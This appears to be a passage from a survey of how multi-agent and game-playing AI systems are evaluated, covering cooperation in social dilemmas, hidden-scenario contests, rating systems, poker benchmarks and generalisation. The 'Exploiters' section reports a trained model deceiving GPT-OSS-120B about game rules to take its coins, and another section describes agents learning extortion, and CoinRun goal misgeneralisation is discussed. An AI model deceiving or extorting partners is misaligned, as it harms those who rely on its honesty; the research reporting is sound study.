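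- Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins per round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then asks for a number of coins. If the requests add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests. They then see each other's hands and requests.

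In Trust-and-Split, the best joint policy is to be honest about the hands and give all the coins to the winner. The winner gets 100 points and the other player gets none, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Asking for everything is equivalent to defecting. It always earns more points in the current round, and it guarantees an average of at least 27.5 against anyone.

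The first experiments used self-play to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each player tries to increase its own reward. All the models learned greedy policies in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with a higher reward than two greedy players would get, but lost that advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

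The team then tried Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player could have expected. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if the player's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

$$C_t = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1$$

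where $A_t^1$ is the agent's own advantage in round $t$ and $A_t^2$ is its partner's. The sum adds up the agent's earlier advantages, with a discount $\gamma$ that gives recent rounds more weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, this term favours actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the partner.

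Suppose that defecting now has an advantage of 2 for Anna and −3 for Beth, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If Anna's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, then $C_t = 2 - 4.86 = -2.86$, and training makes her less likely to defect. If it was −2 because Beth defected, then $C_t = 2 + 4.86 = 6.86$, and training makes Anna more likely to defect in return. In the prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues found that agents trained this way behaved much like tit-for-tat.

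The method needs the partner's rewards during training, but not afterwards. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) attributes part of the method's success to a strong initial bias toward cooperation, which arises when researchers estimate advantages in a standard way. Piche and colleagues estimated advantages differently, so it's unclear how much this bias explains their results.

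The next table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents come from ordinary training, and the cooperative agents from training that rewarded each player for both players' total points.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
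| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Like tit-for-tat, the Advantage Alignment agents lose a little by being willing to cooperate. They earn 26.2 with greedy partners, when asking for everything would have guaranteed 27.5. But they earn about 14 points more with each other than greedy agents earn with each other. Unlike tit-for-tat, they also take some advantage of unconditional cooperators.

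In a pool with one agent of each kind, Advantage Alignment would average 37.6, the greedy agent 36.0 and the cooperative agent 34.8. These differences are too small to rank the agents, given how much the training runs varied. Their partners' averages differ much more, at 36.2, 23.7 and 48.5 respectively. A tester who looked only at the agents' own scores would miss most of the difference between the agents.

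Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs in Trust-and-Split ended up greedy. If those two scored 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 describes neither group well. When the researchers reused their Qwen settings for Olmo3, a model from another family, all three Advantage Alignment runs began to produce malformed text after about 400 training steps.

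The 41.6 is a self-play score, because the team paired agents from the same training run. Agents from separate runs might disagree about what counts as cheating and punish each other for honest requests. A cross-play test would show whether this happens.

### Exploiters that learn to cooperate

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters to exploit frozen language models in Trust-and-Split. The first target was GPT-OSS-120B, which also lost heavily in the bargaining experiments of Wang, Politi and colleagues. After about 50 training steps, the exploiter began to profit at the target's expense. For example, it claimed that scissors beats rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted this. A single run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano produced the same kind of deception.

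The exploiters trained against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. This is fairly good evidence that the agents are robust, because the same method had found weaknesses in other models. However, the runs against GPT-OSS-120B took about 56 hours each, while those against the aligned agents took about 12. The larger model is presumably slower to reply, so we can't infer from the hours how much training each exploiter received.

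An exploiter's failure also means something different here than in a zero-sum game. In poker, an opponent that maximises its own winnings also maximises the target's losses. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the opponent that earns the most against tit-for-tat leaves it with 27 points, while one that minimises its score leaves it with 9. To estimate a security value in a social dilemma, testers must train an attacker to minimise the target's score. The exploiters in Trust-and-Split maximised their own, so they tested whether a selfish partner would profit from cheating, which is perhaps a more realistic question.

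Adapting to a partner can make an agent exploitable. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained an agent on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a wide range of simple partners. It learned to identify which kind of partner it had and switch to the best response within a match. They then froze its parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion: steering the adaptive agent into cooperating on unfair terms and keeping the larger share of the points.

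When two such extorters trained together, their attempts to steer each other led both to cooperate more. Training agents half the time against simple partners and half the time against other learners produced the same outcome in one step. Agents ended up defecting if they trained without the simple partners or were told whom they were facing. Varied partners therefore helped produce cooperation, but the experiment with the frozen agent shows that a policy can adapt well to unfamiliar partners and still be exploitable.

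### The same models under different rules

Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round of games with a known length. The newest Google models cooperated until the other player could no longer punish them, then defected, a strategy that is also the best response to tit-for-tat.

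A low cooperation rate doesn't show that a model is unable to cooperate, because defection may be the sensible choice under the rules of the test. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, therefore gave six models the same four dilemmas under different rules:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- With reputation, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
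- With mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance.
- With contracts, players can agree to pay each other depending on what they do.

The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and tested all combinations of models. They also simulated, over 1,000 steps, a population in which models that earned more became more common. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

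| Rules | Average with equal numbers of each model | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In single rounds, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. The same models often cooperated once the rules made it worthwhile, so single-round results alone might mislead a tester into calling them defensive. The models handled reputation badly, and cooperated even less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

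Selection raised cooperation under every set of rules for which the team could calculate it, except the single round. A different starting mix might not give the same result, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under all the rules.

The averages also don't show which models benefit. With contracts, Google's Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than full cooperation would yield, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games. They also stress that performance in a general-sum game is meaningful only relative to a population.

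A model can become more defensive when its prompt includes more of the game's history. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play together for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Across seven models and four games, cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see eighty. Much of the cooperation returned when the experimenters replaced the real history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, so the decline came largely from the content of the history rather than the length of the prompt. A cooperation score from a short match may therefore not hold in a long one, even though the network is the same.

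### When maximin play is reasonable

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the maximin policy is to always defect. Whether this is wise depends on the likely partners. Over ten rounds, always defecting earns 1 point more than tit-for-tat against a constant defector, but 16 points less against a tit-for-tat player. If all partners are of these two kinds, tit-for-tat has the higher average when more than one in 17 plays tit-for-tat. Always defecting makes sense only if nearly all partners defect, or if there are enough unconditional cooperators to exploit.

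In other general-sum games, a player can do just as well or even better by playing maximin. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) gives the following example, with Anna's payoff first in each cell.

| | Beth plays X | Beth plays Y | Beth plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna plays X | 1, 1 | 2, 9 | 7, 8 |
| Anna plays Y | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Anna plays Z | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 6 |

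If the players can't randomise, the only equilibrium is for both to play Y, which gives them 5 each. The maximin choice is Z, because its worst payoff is 4, compared with 1 for X and 3 for Y. If both play Z, each gets 6. Even if Beth works out that Anna will play Z and chooses her best response, X, Anna still gets more than Beth, 8 compared with 7.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in many games, both players do better when they both play maximin than in any equilibrium. This requires one player to have at least three actions and the other at least two, so it can't happen in a game with two actions each. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual defection is both the maximin outcome and the equilibrium of a single round.

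Maximin is also practical when a player knows little about the others. The player needs to know only their own payoffs, and avoids the crash that happens in Chicken when each driver plays for a different equilibrium. Maximin is therefore a sensible choice for a single meeting with a stranger when failing to coordinate would be very harmful. It is harder to justify over many meetings, because a player can risk one round to find out whether the other will cooperate.

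Researchers can require a policy to be safe and also to meet other criteria. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) adopts three criteria from earlier work. An agent should earn nearly as much as a best response against a chosen set of opponents, and nearly its maximin value against anyone. When it plays a copy of itself, neither player should be able to do better without the other doing worse. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat passes this last test but always-defect does not. Tit-for-tat also meets the safety criterion, because the one round it loses to a defector hardly affects its average over a long match. Whether it meets the first criterion depends on the chosen opponents, because it does nearly as well as possible against defectors and other tit-for-tat players but never exploits an unconditional cooperator.

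## Contests with hidden scenarios and public rankings

A developer who knows which opponents and partners a test will use can tune an agent to them, and a good score may then reflect the tuning rather than general skill. Some contests prevent this by keeping part of the test hidden until developers have submitted their agents. Public rankings of language models usually hide much less, but they compare many models and add new ones as companies release them.

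### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a large set of hidden tests for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical setting, including the map, the objects and the rules. The background population is a group of agents that the researchers prepared in advance. Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents never meet the background population before the test.

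During the test, the organisers give some of the places in the game to the developer's agents, the focal population, and the rest to background agents. The score is the average return of the focal agents:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $m$ is the number of focal agents and $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total reward in a game. The background agents' rewards don't count.

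This design makes new tests easy to create, because researchers can change the background population instead of programming a new game. Melting Pot began with over 80 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 250 scenarios in more than 50 substrates. A good score is evidence only that a policy can handle unfamiliar co-players in a familiar substrate.

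Developers can submit a group of agents that trained together, but the organisers draw each focal agent from the group independently, so the same agent may fill several places. If one agent in the group always does the cleaning, the focal agents could include no cleaners or only cleaners. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often did worse in new scenarios than agents trained to maximise their own.

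### Resident and visitor modes

A scenario is in resident mode if focal agents outnumber background agents, and in visitor mode if background agents are the majority. Leibo and colleagues compare this to making self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so they need to drive well in both cases.

The difference matters in Clean Up, one of the substrates. Players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. In a simplified version with ten players, each player who cleans adds 2 points to everyone's score and loses 5 points. Cleaning always lowers a player's own score by 3, but everyone gets 15 points if they all clean and 0 if nobody does. In the table, the background agents always clean.

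| Focal agents | Mode | Focal average | Background average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that never cleans | Visitor | 18 | 13 |
| One that always cleans | Visitor | 15 | 15 |
| Eight that never clean | Resident | 4 | −1 |
| Eight that always clean | Resident | 15 | 15 |

In visitor mode, the agent that never cleans gets the better score because nine others do the work. It does poorly in resident mode, where eight such agents have almost nobody left to exploit. Visitor mode is better for testing whether an agent can recognise and follow other players' customs, such as taking turns at the river, while resident mode tests whether a group keeps cooperating when a few strangers are present. If the two background agents in the last row never cleaned, the eight cleaners would average 11 points and the background agents would get 16.

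Melting Pot also has a universalization mode, in which copies of one policy fill every player slot. It tests what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. Because this mode includes no unfamiliar agents, Leibo and colleagues use it to diagnose failures rather than to measure generalisation.

The background population's average return is a useful second measure because it shows whether other players lose when the focal agent scores highly. In visitor mode, the agent that never cleans scores 3 points more than the cleaner but lowers the score of each of the other nine players by 2. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that such losses may indicate how an agent would affect people, and they also suggest measuring how unequally the losses are distributed. They don't just add up all the players' rewards, because the total is always zero in a zero-sum game.

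### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, applied this design to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five settings, all in text:

- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.
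- In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, although a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- In Haggling, merchants negotiate the price of fruit.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep working for their pay.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers happy.

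The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams couldn't win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote the code around the model, including the code that handled its memory, its calculations and the way it received information. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 hidden scenarios with different times, places, numbers of players and background agents.

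On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score in each scenario) to 1 (the highest), the agents averaged 0.426. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but below 0.5 in most. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent, and most of the others did about as well or significantly worse. The average is a little harder to interpret than the comparison with the baseline, because a score of 1 may be unattainable with some background agents, such as those that stubbornly stick to a plan.

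Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have overfitted to the public scenarios. This is plausible, but the hidden scenarios may also have been harder, because the background agents in development were all inclined to cooperate and some of the hidden ones were not. If the rational baseline's score dropped just as much between the two phases, overfitting would be a less likely cause.

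The contest is weak evidence about current language models because Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards and sometimes produced text unrelated to the task.

### Inferring abilities from scores

An average score doesn't show what an agent is good at, so before the contest the Concordia organisers tagged each setting with the abilities they thought it required. Smith and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each tag affected the agents' scores. The tags for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

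These estimates are uncertain because there are only five settings, and all except Haggling have the persuasion tag. If agents found Haggling easy for some other reason, such as its simple structure, the regression could wrongly suggest that they have difficulty with persuasion. Only Pub Coordination has the coordination tag, so the effect of coordination is also hard to separate from the effects of that setting's other features.

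To estimate the abilities of individual agents, Smith and colleagues used a method called Measurement Layouts. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, explain a version of it that they applied to an earlier contest based on Melting Pot. For each entry, the model estimates an ability $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 for each demand $j$, such as following conventions. It also estimates a base chance $\rho$, which applies whenever a demand is absent. If $\delta_j$ is 1 when a scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the expected score is

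$$\Lambda = \prod_j \big[(1-\delta_j)\rho + \delta_j\theta_j\big]$$

Suppose there are seven demands and an entry has a base chance of 0.95 for each. In a scenario with none of the demands, its expected score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. If a scenario requires only that it follow a convention, and its ability to do so is 0.6, its expected score is 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44. The method estimates the abilities that best explain many actual scores. Because the model multiplies the terms, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another.

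The Melting Pot contest had 23 teams and 51 hidden scenarios. The highest-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did particularly well in scenarios that did not require the listed social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours. The winner used a hand-written policy tailored to particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't matter.

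The winner's policy is good evidence that hiding the co-players doesn't stop developers from specialising in the setting. The base chances are weaker evidence. Many of the demands appear in only a few scenarios, so in most scenarios the base chance has a large effect on the expected score. Entries with high scores would therefore tend to have high base chances in any case. The researchers also kept only the demands that went with lower scores and removed duplicates, which left seven of the original 16. They acknowledge that the leaders may have been more competent in general.

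In Concordia, the best agents differed from the rational baseline mainly in their higher estimated ability to persuade. The lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Overlapping tags are a problem for these estimates too.

### How Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings work

Rankings of released models usually summarise wins and losses as ratings. The calculation has two steps. The first turns the difference between two ratings into a predicted result. If Anna's rating is $R_A$ and Beth's is $R_B$, the probability that Anna wins is

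$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 to 91%. These chances depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them.

The second step finds ratings that fit the actual results. The Elo system, developed for chess, adjusts both ratings after every game in proportion to how surprising the result was:

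$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(s - P)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, $P$ is the predicted probability, and $K$ controls the size of the change. If $K$ is 20 and Anna beats an equally rated Beth, Anna gains 10 points and Beth loses 10.

A Bradley-Terry model uses the same prediction formula as Elo but fits the ratings to all the games at once, so that the full set of results is as likely as possible. If Anna has won 75 of her 100 games against Beth and neither has played anyone else, the best fit puts Anna 191 points ahead. Elo is convenient for people because their skill changes over time, while Bradley-Terry suits a released model, whose network stays the same, so the order of its games doesn't matter. Many rankings described as Elo ratings use Bradley-Terry.

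### Ten games and 39 models

Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run Game Arena, a public contest for language models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the contest combines ten games into one ranking. Six are board games, including chess, checkers and a version of Hex with hidden stones. The others are poker, bargaining, a word game like Codenames, and a coin-collecting game for teams.

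Playing every possible match many times would be expensive, so the software estimates a confidence level for which model in each pair is stronger. Pairs at 95% or less play their full quota of games. Above 95%, the quota shrinks, for example from 100 games to 78 at 98% confidence. By November 2026 the models had played 147,015 matches, 62% fewer than with full quotas, at a cost of about $1.4 million. A Bradley-Terry model then fits one rating per model, giving each game equal total weight.

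The next table shows the leaders and one lower-ranked model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The results run to 11 November, except the poker results, which stop on 8 October and include only 28 models.

| Model | Overall rating (95% interval) | Rank in chess | Rank in Dots and Boxes | Rank in poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 (416–432) | 1 | 39 | Not ranked |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 (354–368) | 5 | 5 | Not ranked |
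| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 (349–364) | 8 | 1 | Not ranked |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 (306–321) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 (277–290) | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 201 (193–210) | 6 | 21 | 28 |

Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of its nine games and second in two, which is strong evidence of broad competence at games like these. It came last in the ninth, Dots and Boxes, where players take turns drawing lines to complete squares. This failure is not visible in its overall rating. It produced more than twice as much text per turn in that game as any other model, so it may have run into a practical problem, such as a time or length limit, rather than misunderstood the game.

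Two models can also reach nearly the same rating with different strengths. In an earlier release with 23 models, Claude Opus 5 was rated 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol 243. Claude won their matches in every board game except chess, while GPT won at poker and bargaining.

Game Arena's leaders change quickly. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. By November, Gemini 3 Flash was 23rd overall.

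The team games test cooperation only between copies of the same model, so, like self-play scores, they don't show how well a model cooperates with different partners. Converting every match into a win, draw or loss also works poorly for bargaining, where both players earn points if they agree and nothing if they don't. If the player with more points counts as the winner, a model that accepts a deal worth 6 points to itself and 7 to its partner loses the match. Refusing the deal would have earned it a draw, so the rating may reward models for turning down good deals.

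On Arena, another well-known ranking, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first in the last week of November with 1,527 ± 10 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520 ± 5, which is effectively a tie. The tenth model had 1,501 points, so voters would be expected to prefer the leader to it only about 54% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth on this general list but first on a separate list for web design. These ratings measure which answers people like, which may have little to do with how well a model copes with an opponent.

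### Poker against one strong opponent

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against a single opponent instead of one another. The opponent was GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that plays close to a Nash equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em without any tools. A method called AIVAT removed much of the luck from the results, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten.

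The table gives results in big blinds per 100 hands. Multiplying them by 10 gives thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit used in the earlier poker results.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.5 |
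| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Always fold | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Always check or call | −241.1 ± 26.2 |
| Always bet everything | −380.6 ± 4.3 |

Always folding gives better results here than GPT-4 gets, and Grok 4 does about as well as a player who never looks at the cards. The best models do much better, and newer ones have improved further. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* (2026), a page that collects results, lists figures for May that appear to put GPT-5.5's loss at 13.2. With an aid called PokerSkill, its loss fell to 5.7. No major language model had beaten the program by June, according to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*.

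Some of the losses come from simple errors. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. The models also have a weakness that GTO Wizard AI doesn't exploit, because it plays the same way against everyone. When GPT-5.3 faces an opening bet, it raises again only with its very best hands, so an opponent who noticed this could fold to those raises.

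Provost and colleagues distinguish two types of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that loses chips even against equilibrium play. A frequency mistake is an action that belongs in the equilibrium but that the player takes too often or too rarely. The benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes, because frequency mistakes lose nothing on average against equilibrium play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always plays rock breaks even on average against one who plays at random.

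A comparison with Slumbot, one of the competition programs discussed earlier, suggests how much the benchmark could understate a program's exploitability. GTO Wizard AI beat the 2018 champion version of Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Local best response had won as much as 402 per 100 hands from the 2016 version, about twenty times more. The versions differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. GPT-5.3 loses 16 per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, slightly less than Slumbot does, and an attacker might likewise win far more from it.

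The benchmark also can't measure how well a model exploits weak players, because its opponent makes almost no mistakes. A tournament with weaker opponents can measure this. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues) asked language models to write poker programs and entered the programs in six-player tournaments. Programs from the top models tended to play in a balanced or aggressive style, while those from lower-ranked models tended to be more defensive. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that caution is a bigger disadvantage when opponents make mistakes a player could exploit.

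### What ratings miss

Bradley-Terry ratings use a single number to describe each player's strength against every opponent. For example, a ranking might include four rock-paper-scissors programs: one always plays rock, one always plays paper, one always plays scissors, and one picks at random. If every pair plays equally often, all four get the same rating. The model then predicts that each will win half its games against any other, although paper beats rock every time. It also gives the random player, which nobody can exploit, the same rating as three programs that an opponent can beat every time by playing the right move.

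The choice of opponents can change a model's rating even when the model stays the same. Plomecka and colleagues simulated adding each model to the pool as if it were new, using a version of their software that quickly stopped scheduling one-sided matches. The ratings of the three leading models were 61 to 71 points lower than in the real ranking, mainly because the new schedule gave more weight to closely matched opponents. That drop is about as large as the 63-point gap between first and second place. The order of the models was more stable. When the real pool grew from 23 to 39 models, none of the 15 models whose entries hadn't changed moved by more than one place relative to the others.

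A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out these problems, because it only shows how much the rating might vary if the same models played more games on the same schedule. It doesn't account for opponents that haven't entered.

Rankings also don't involve a search for weaknesses. The attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games loses to human amateurs, so in a large pool its rating would be low and KataGo's would remain high. The Game Arena software would make such an upset even less visible, because it saves money by scheduling fewer games between models with very different ratings. Pairs of models whose ratings in a given game differed by at least 400 points played each other about seven times on average.

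To find such weaknesses, the organisers could train exploiters against the leading models. Provost and colleagues propose a step towards this for their poker benchmark, in which GTO Wizard AI would learn each opponent's habits and adjust its play. A model's losses would then also reflect mistakes in how often it chooses each action.

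## Transfer to unseen environments and tasks

Hidden contests mostly change the other players, but testers can also change the environment by training a policy in one and running it in another. If the policy has learned something general, it should do better in the new environment than it would have without the training.

### Gains and gaps

Suppose a model scores $B_e$ in environment $e$ before any training, and $S_{te}$ in the same environment after training in environment $t$. With $E$ environments in total,

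$$\text{held-in gain} = S_{tt} - B_t \qquad \text{held-out gain} = \frac{1}{E-1}\sum_{e \neq t}\big(S_{te} - B_e\big)$$

The held-in gain is the improvement in the training environment, and the held-out gain is the average improvement in all other environments. An older measure, the generalisation gap, requires only the trained policy's scores. It is the policy's average score in its training environments minus its average score in new ones.

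The generalisation gap and the held-out gain can give conflicting results. Suppose a model scores 20 in a maze and 90 in a simulated shop, and after training in the maze it scores 80 there and 85 in the shop. The generalisation gap is 80 − 85 = −5, which looks excellent because the model does better in the shop than in the maze it trained in, but this is only because the shop was already easy for it. The held-out gain is 85 − 90 = −5, which means that training made the model worse in the shop.

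The result also depends on how far the test is from the training. Tests fall roughly into this order:

- New levels have the same rules and goal but a different layout.
- New rules change how the environment responds, while the agent sees the same kind of input and has the same actions.
- New interfaces change the instructions, tools or format through which the agent works.
- New kinds of task require different knowledge and actions, such as solving equations after training on poker.

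The order is only approximate, since a change of interface can lower a policy's performance more than a new task does. A test can also be further from training than it appears. In Overcooked, for example, an unfamiliar partner can lead a policy into unfamiliar situations even in the same kitchen.

### New levels, and the coin that moved

In the platform game CoinRun, a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right of the level. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and even with 16,000 there was a noticeable gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones. Techniques from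 supervised learning, such as randomly altering the images during training, reduced this gap.

These tests kept the coin at the far right, so they couldn't distinguish an agent that had learned to get the coin from one that had learned to run right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin in the test levels. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

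An agent's return may not reveal this failure. In the original test levels, an agent that only runs to the right earns the full return. Even when the coin is moved, the agent may collect it by accident if it lies along the route.

A low return is also ambiguous. Suppose Anna's agent and Beth's agent each collect the moved coin in 60% of levels. In the other 40%, Anna's agent falls into a pit on its way to the coin, while Beth's agent passes the coin and reaches the right-hand wall. They have the same return, but Anna's agent needs more skill and Beth's has the wrong goal. To tell these failures apart, testers have to record where the agents went and vary features that always occurred together in training.

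### New rules

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) changes only the rules. The agent sees a row of 32 cells, each black or white, and flips one cell per turn. A hidden rule then updates every cell according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The agent has 32 turns to make all the cells one specified colour. Of the 256 possible rules, 30 appear only in the test.

Pan trained agents with seven reinforcement learning methods, using 20 random seeds for each. Every method did worse with the held-out rules. The highest success rate fell from 8.2% to 5.6%, and the lowest from 6.2% to 3.6%.

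For comparison, a planner that knew the true rule succeeded 18.7% of the time, so 5.6% is about 30% of what a fairly simple planner achieves. That rate isn't an upper limit, since the planner tries only 512 random plans per turn and looks eight turns ahead.

Some of the drop may come from harder rules rather than overfitting. Of the 30 held-out rules, 22 are chaotic, meaning that they produce irregular patterns that are hard to control. Pan also tested a controller that infers the hidden rule from the changes it observes. This controller has no trained policy that could overfit, yet its success rate fell from 27.3% to 20.2%. Harder rules would explain this fall, but so would the true rule being missing from the controller's list of candidates. Measuring the planner separately on the training and held-out rules would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

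### New interfaces

A language-model agent works through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, defines its tools and controls what it sees after each action. The same model can do well with one harness and badly with another on the same task.

*HarnessBandit* (Wei, Tu et al., 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 2,000 office and coding tasks through up to six harnesses, then tested it on new tasks from two benchmarks. PinchBench uses OpenClaw, one of the six training harnesses, while ClawEval uses a harness that the model was not trained on.

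Two of the training methods shuffle tasks from several harnesses together, while HarnessBandit uses one harness per update. It favours a harness if the model's attempts through it earn varying rewards, which provides a learning signal, and if the resulting update points in a similar direction to recent updates from the other harnesses.

| Training | PinchBench score (familiar harness) | ClawEval score (new harness) | ClawEval tasks passed in all three attempts |
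|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.330 | 0.534 | 43 of 161 |
| OpenClaw and Codex, shuffled | 0.493 | 0.490 | 32 of 161 |
| Six harnesses, shuffled | 0.331 | 0.510 | 35 of 161 |
| Six harnesses, HarnessBandit | 0.506 | 0.556 | 43 of 161 |

Training on two shuffled harnesses greatly improved the model's performance through a familiar harness but worsened it through a new one. A developer who tested only with OpenClaw would have chosen this model over the untrained one, even though it had become less reliable elsewhere. The benchmarks also contain different tasks, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

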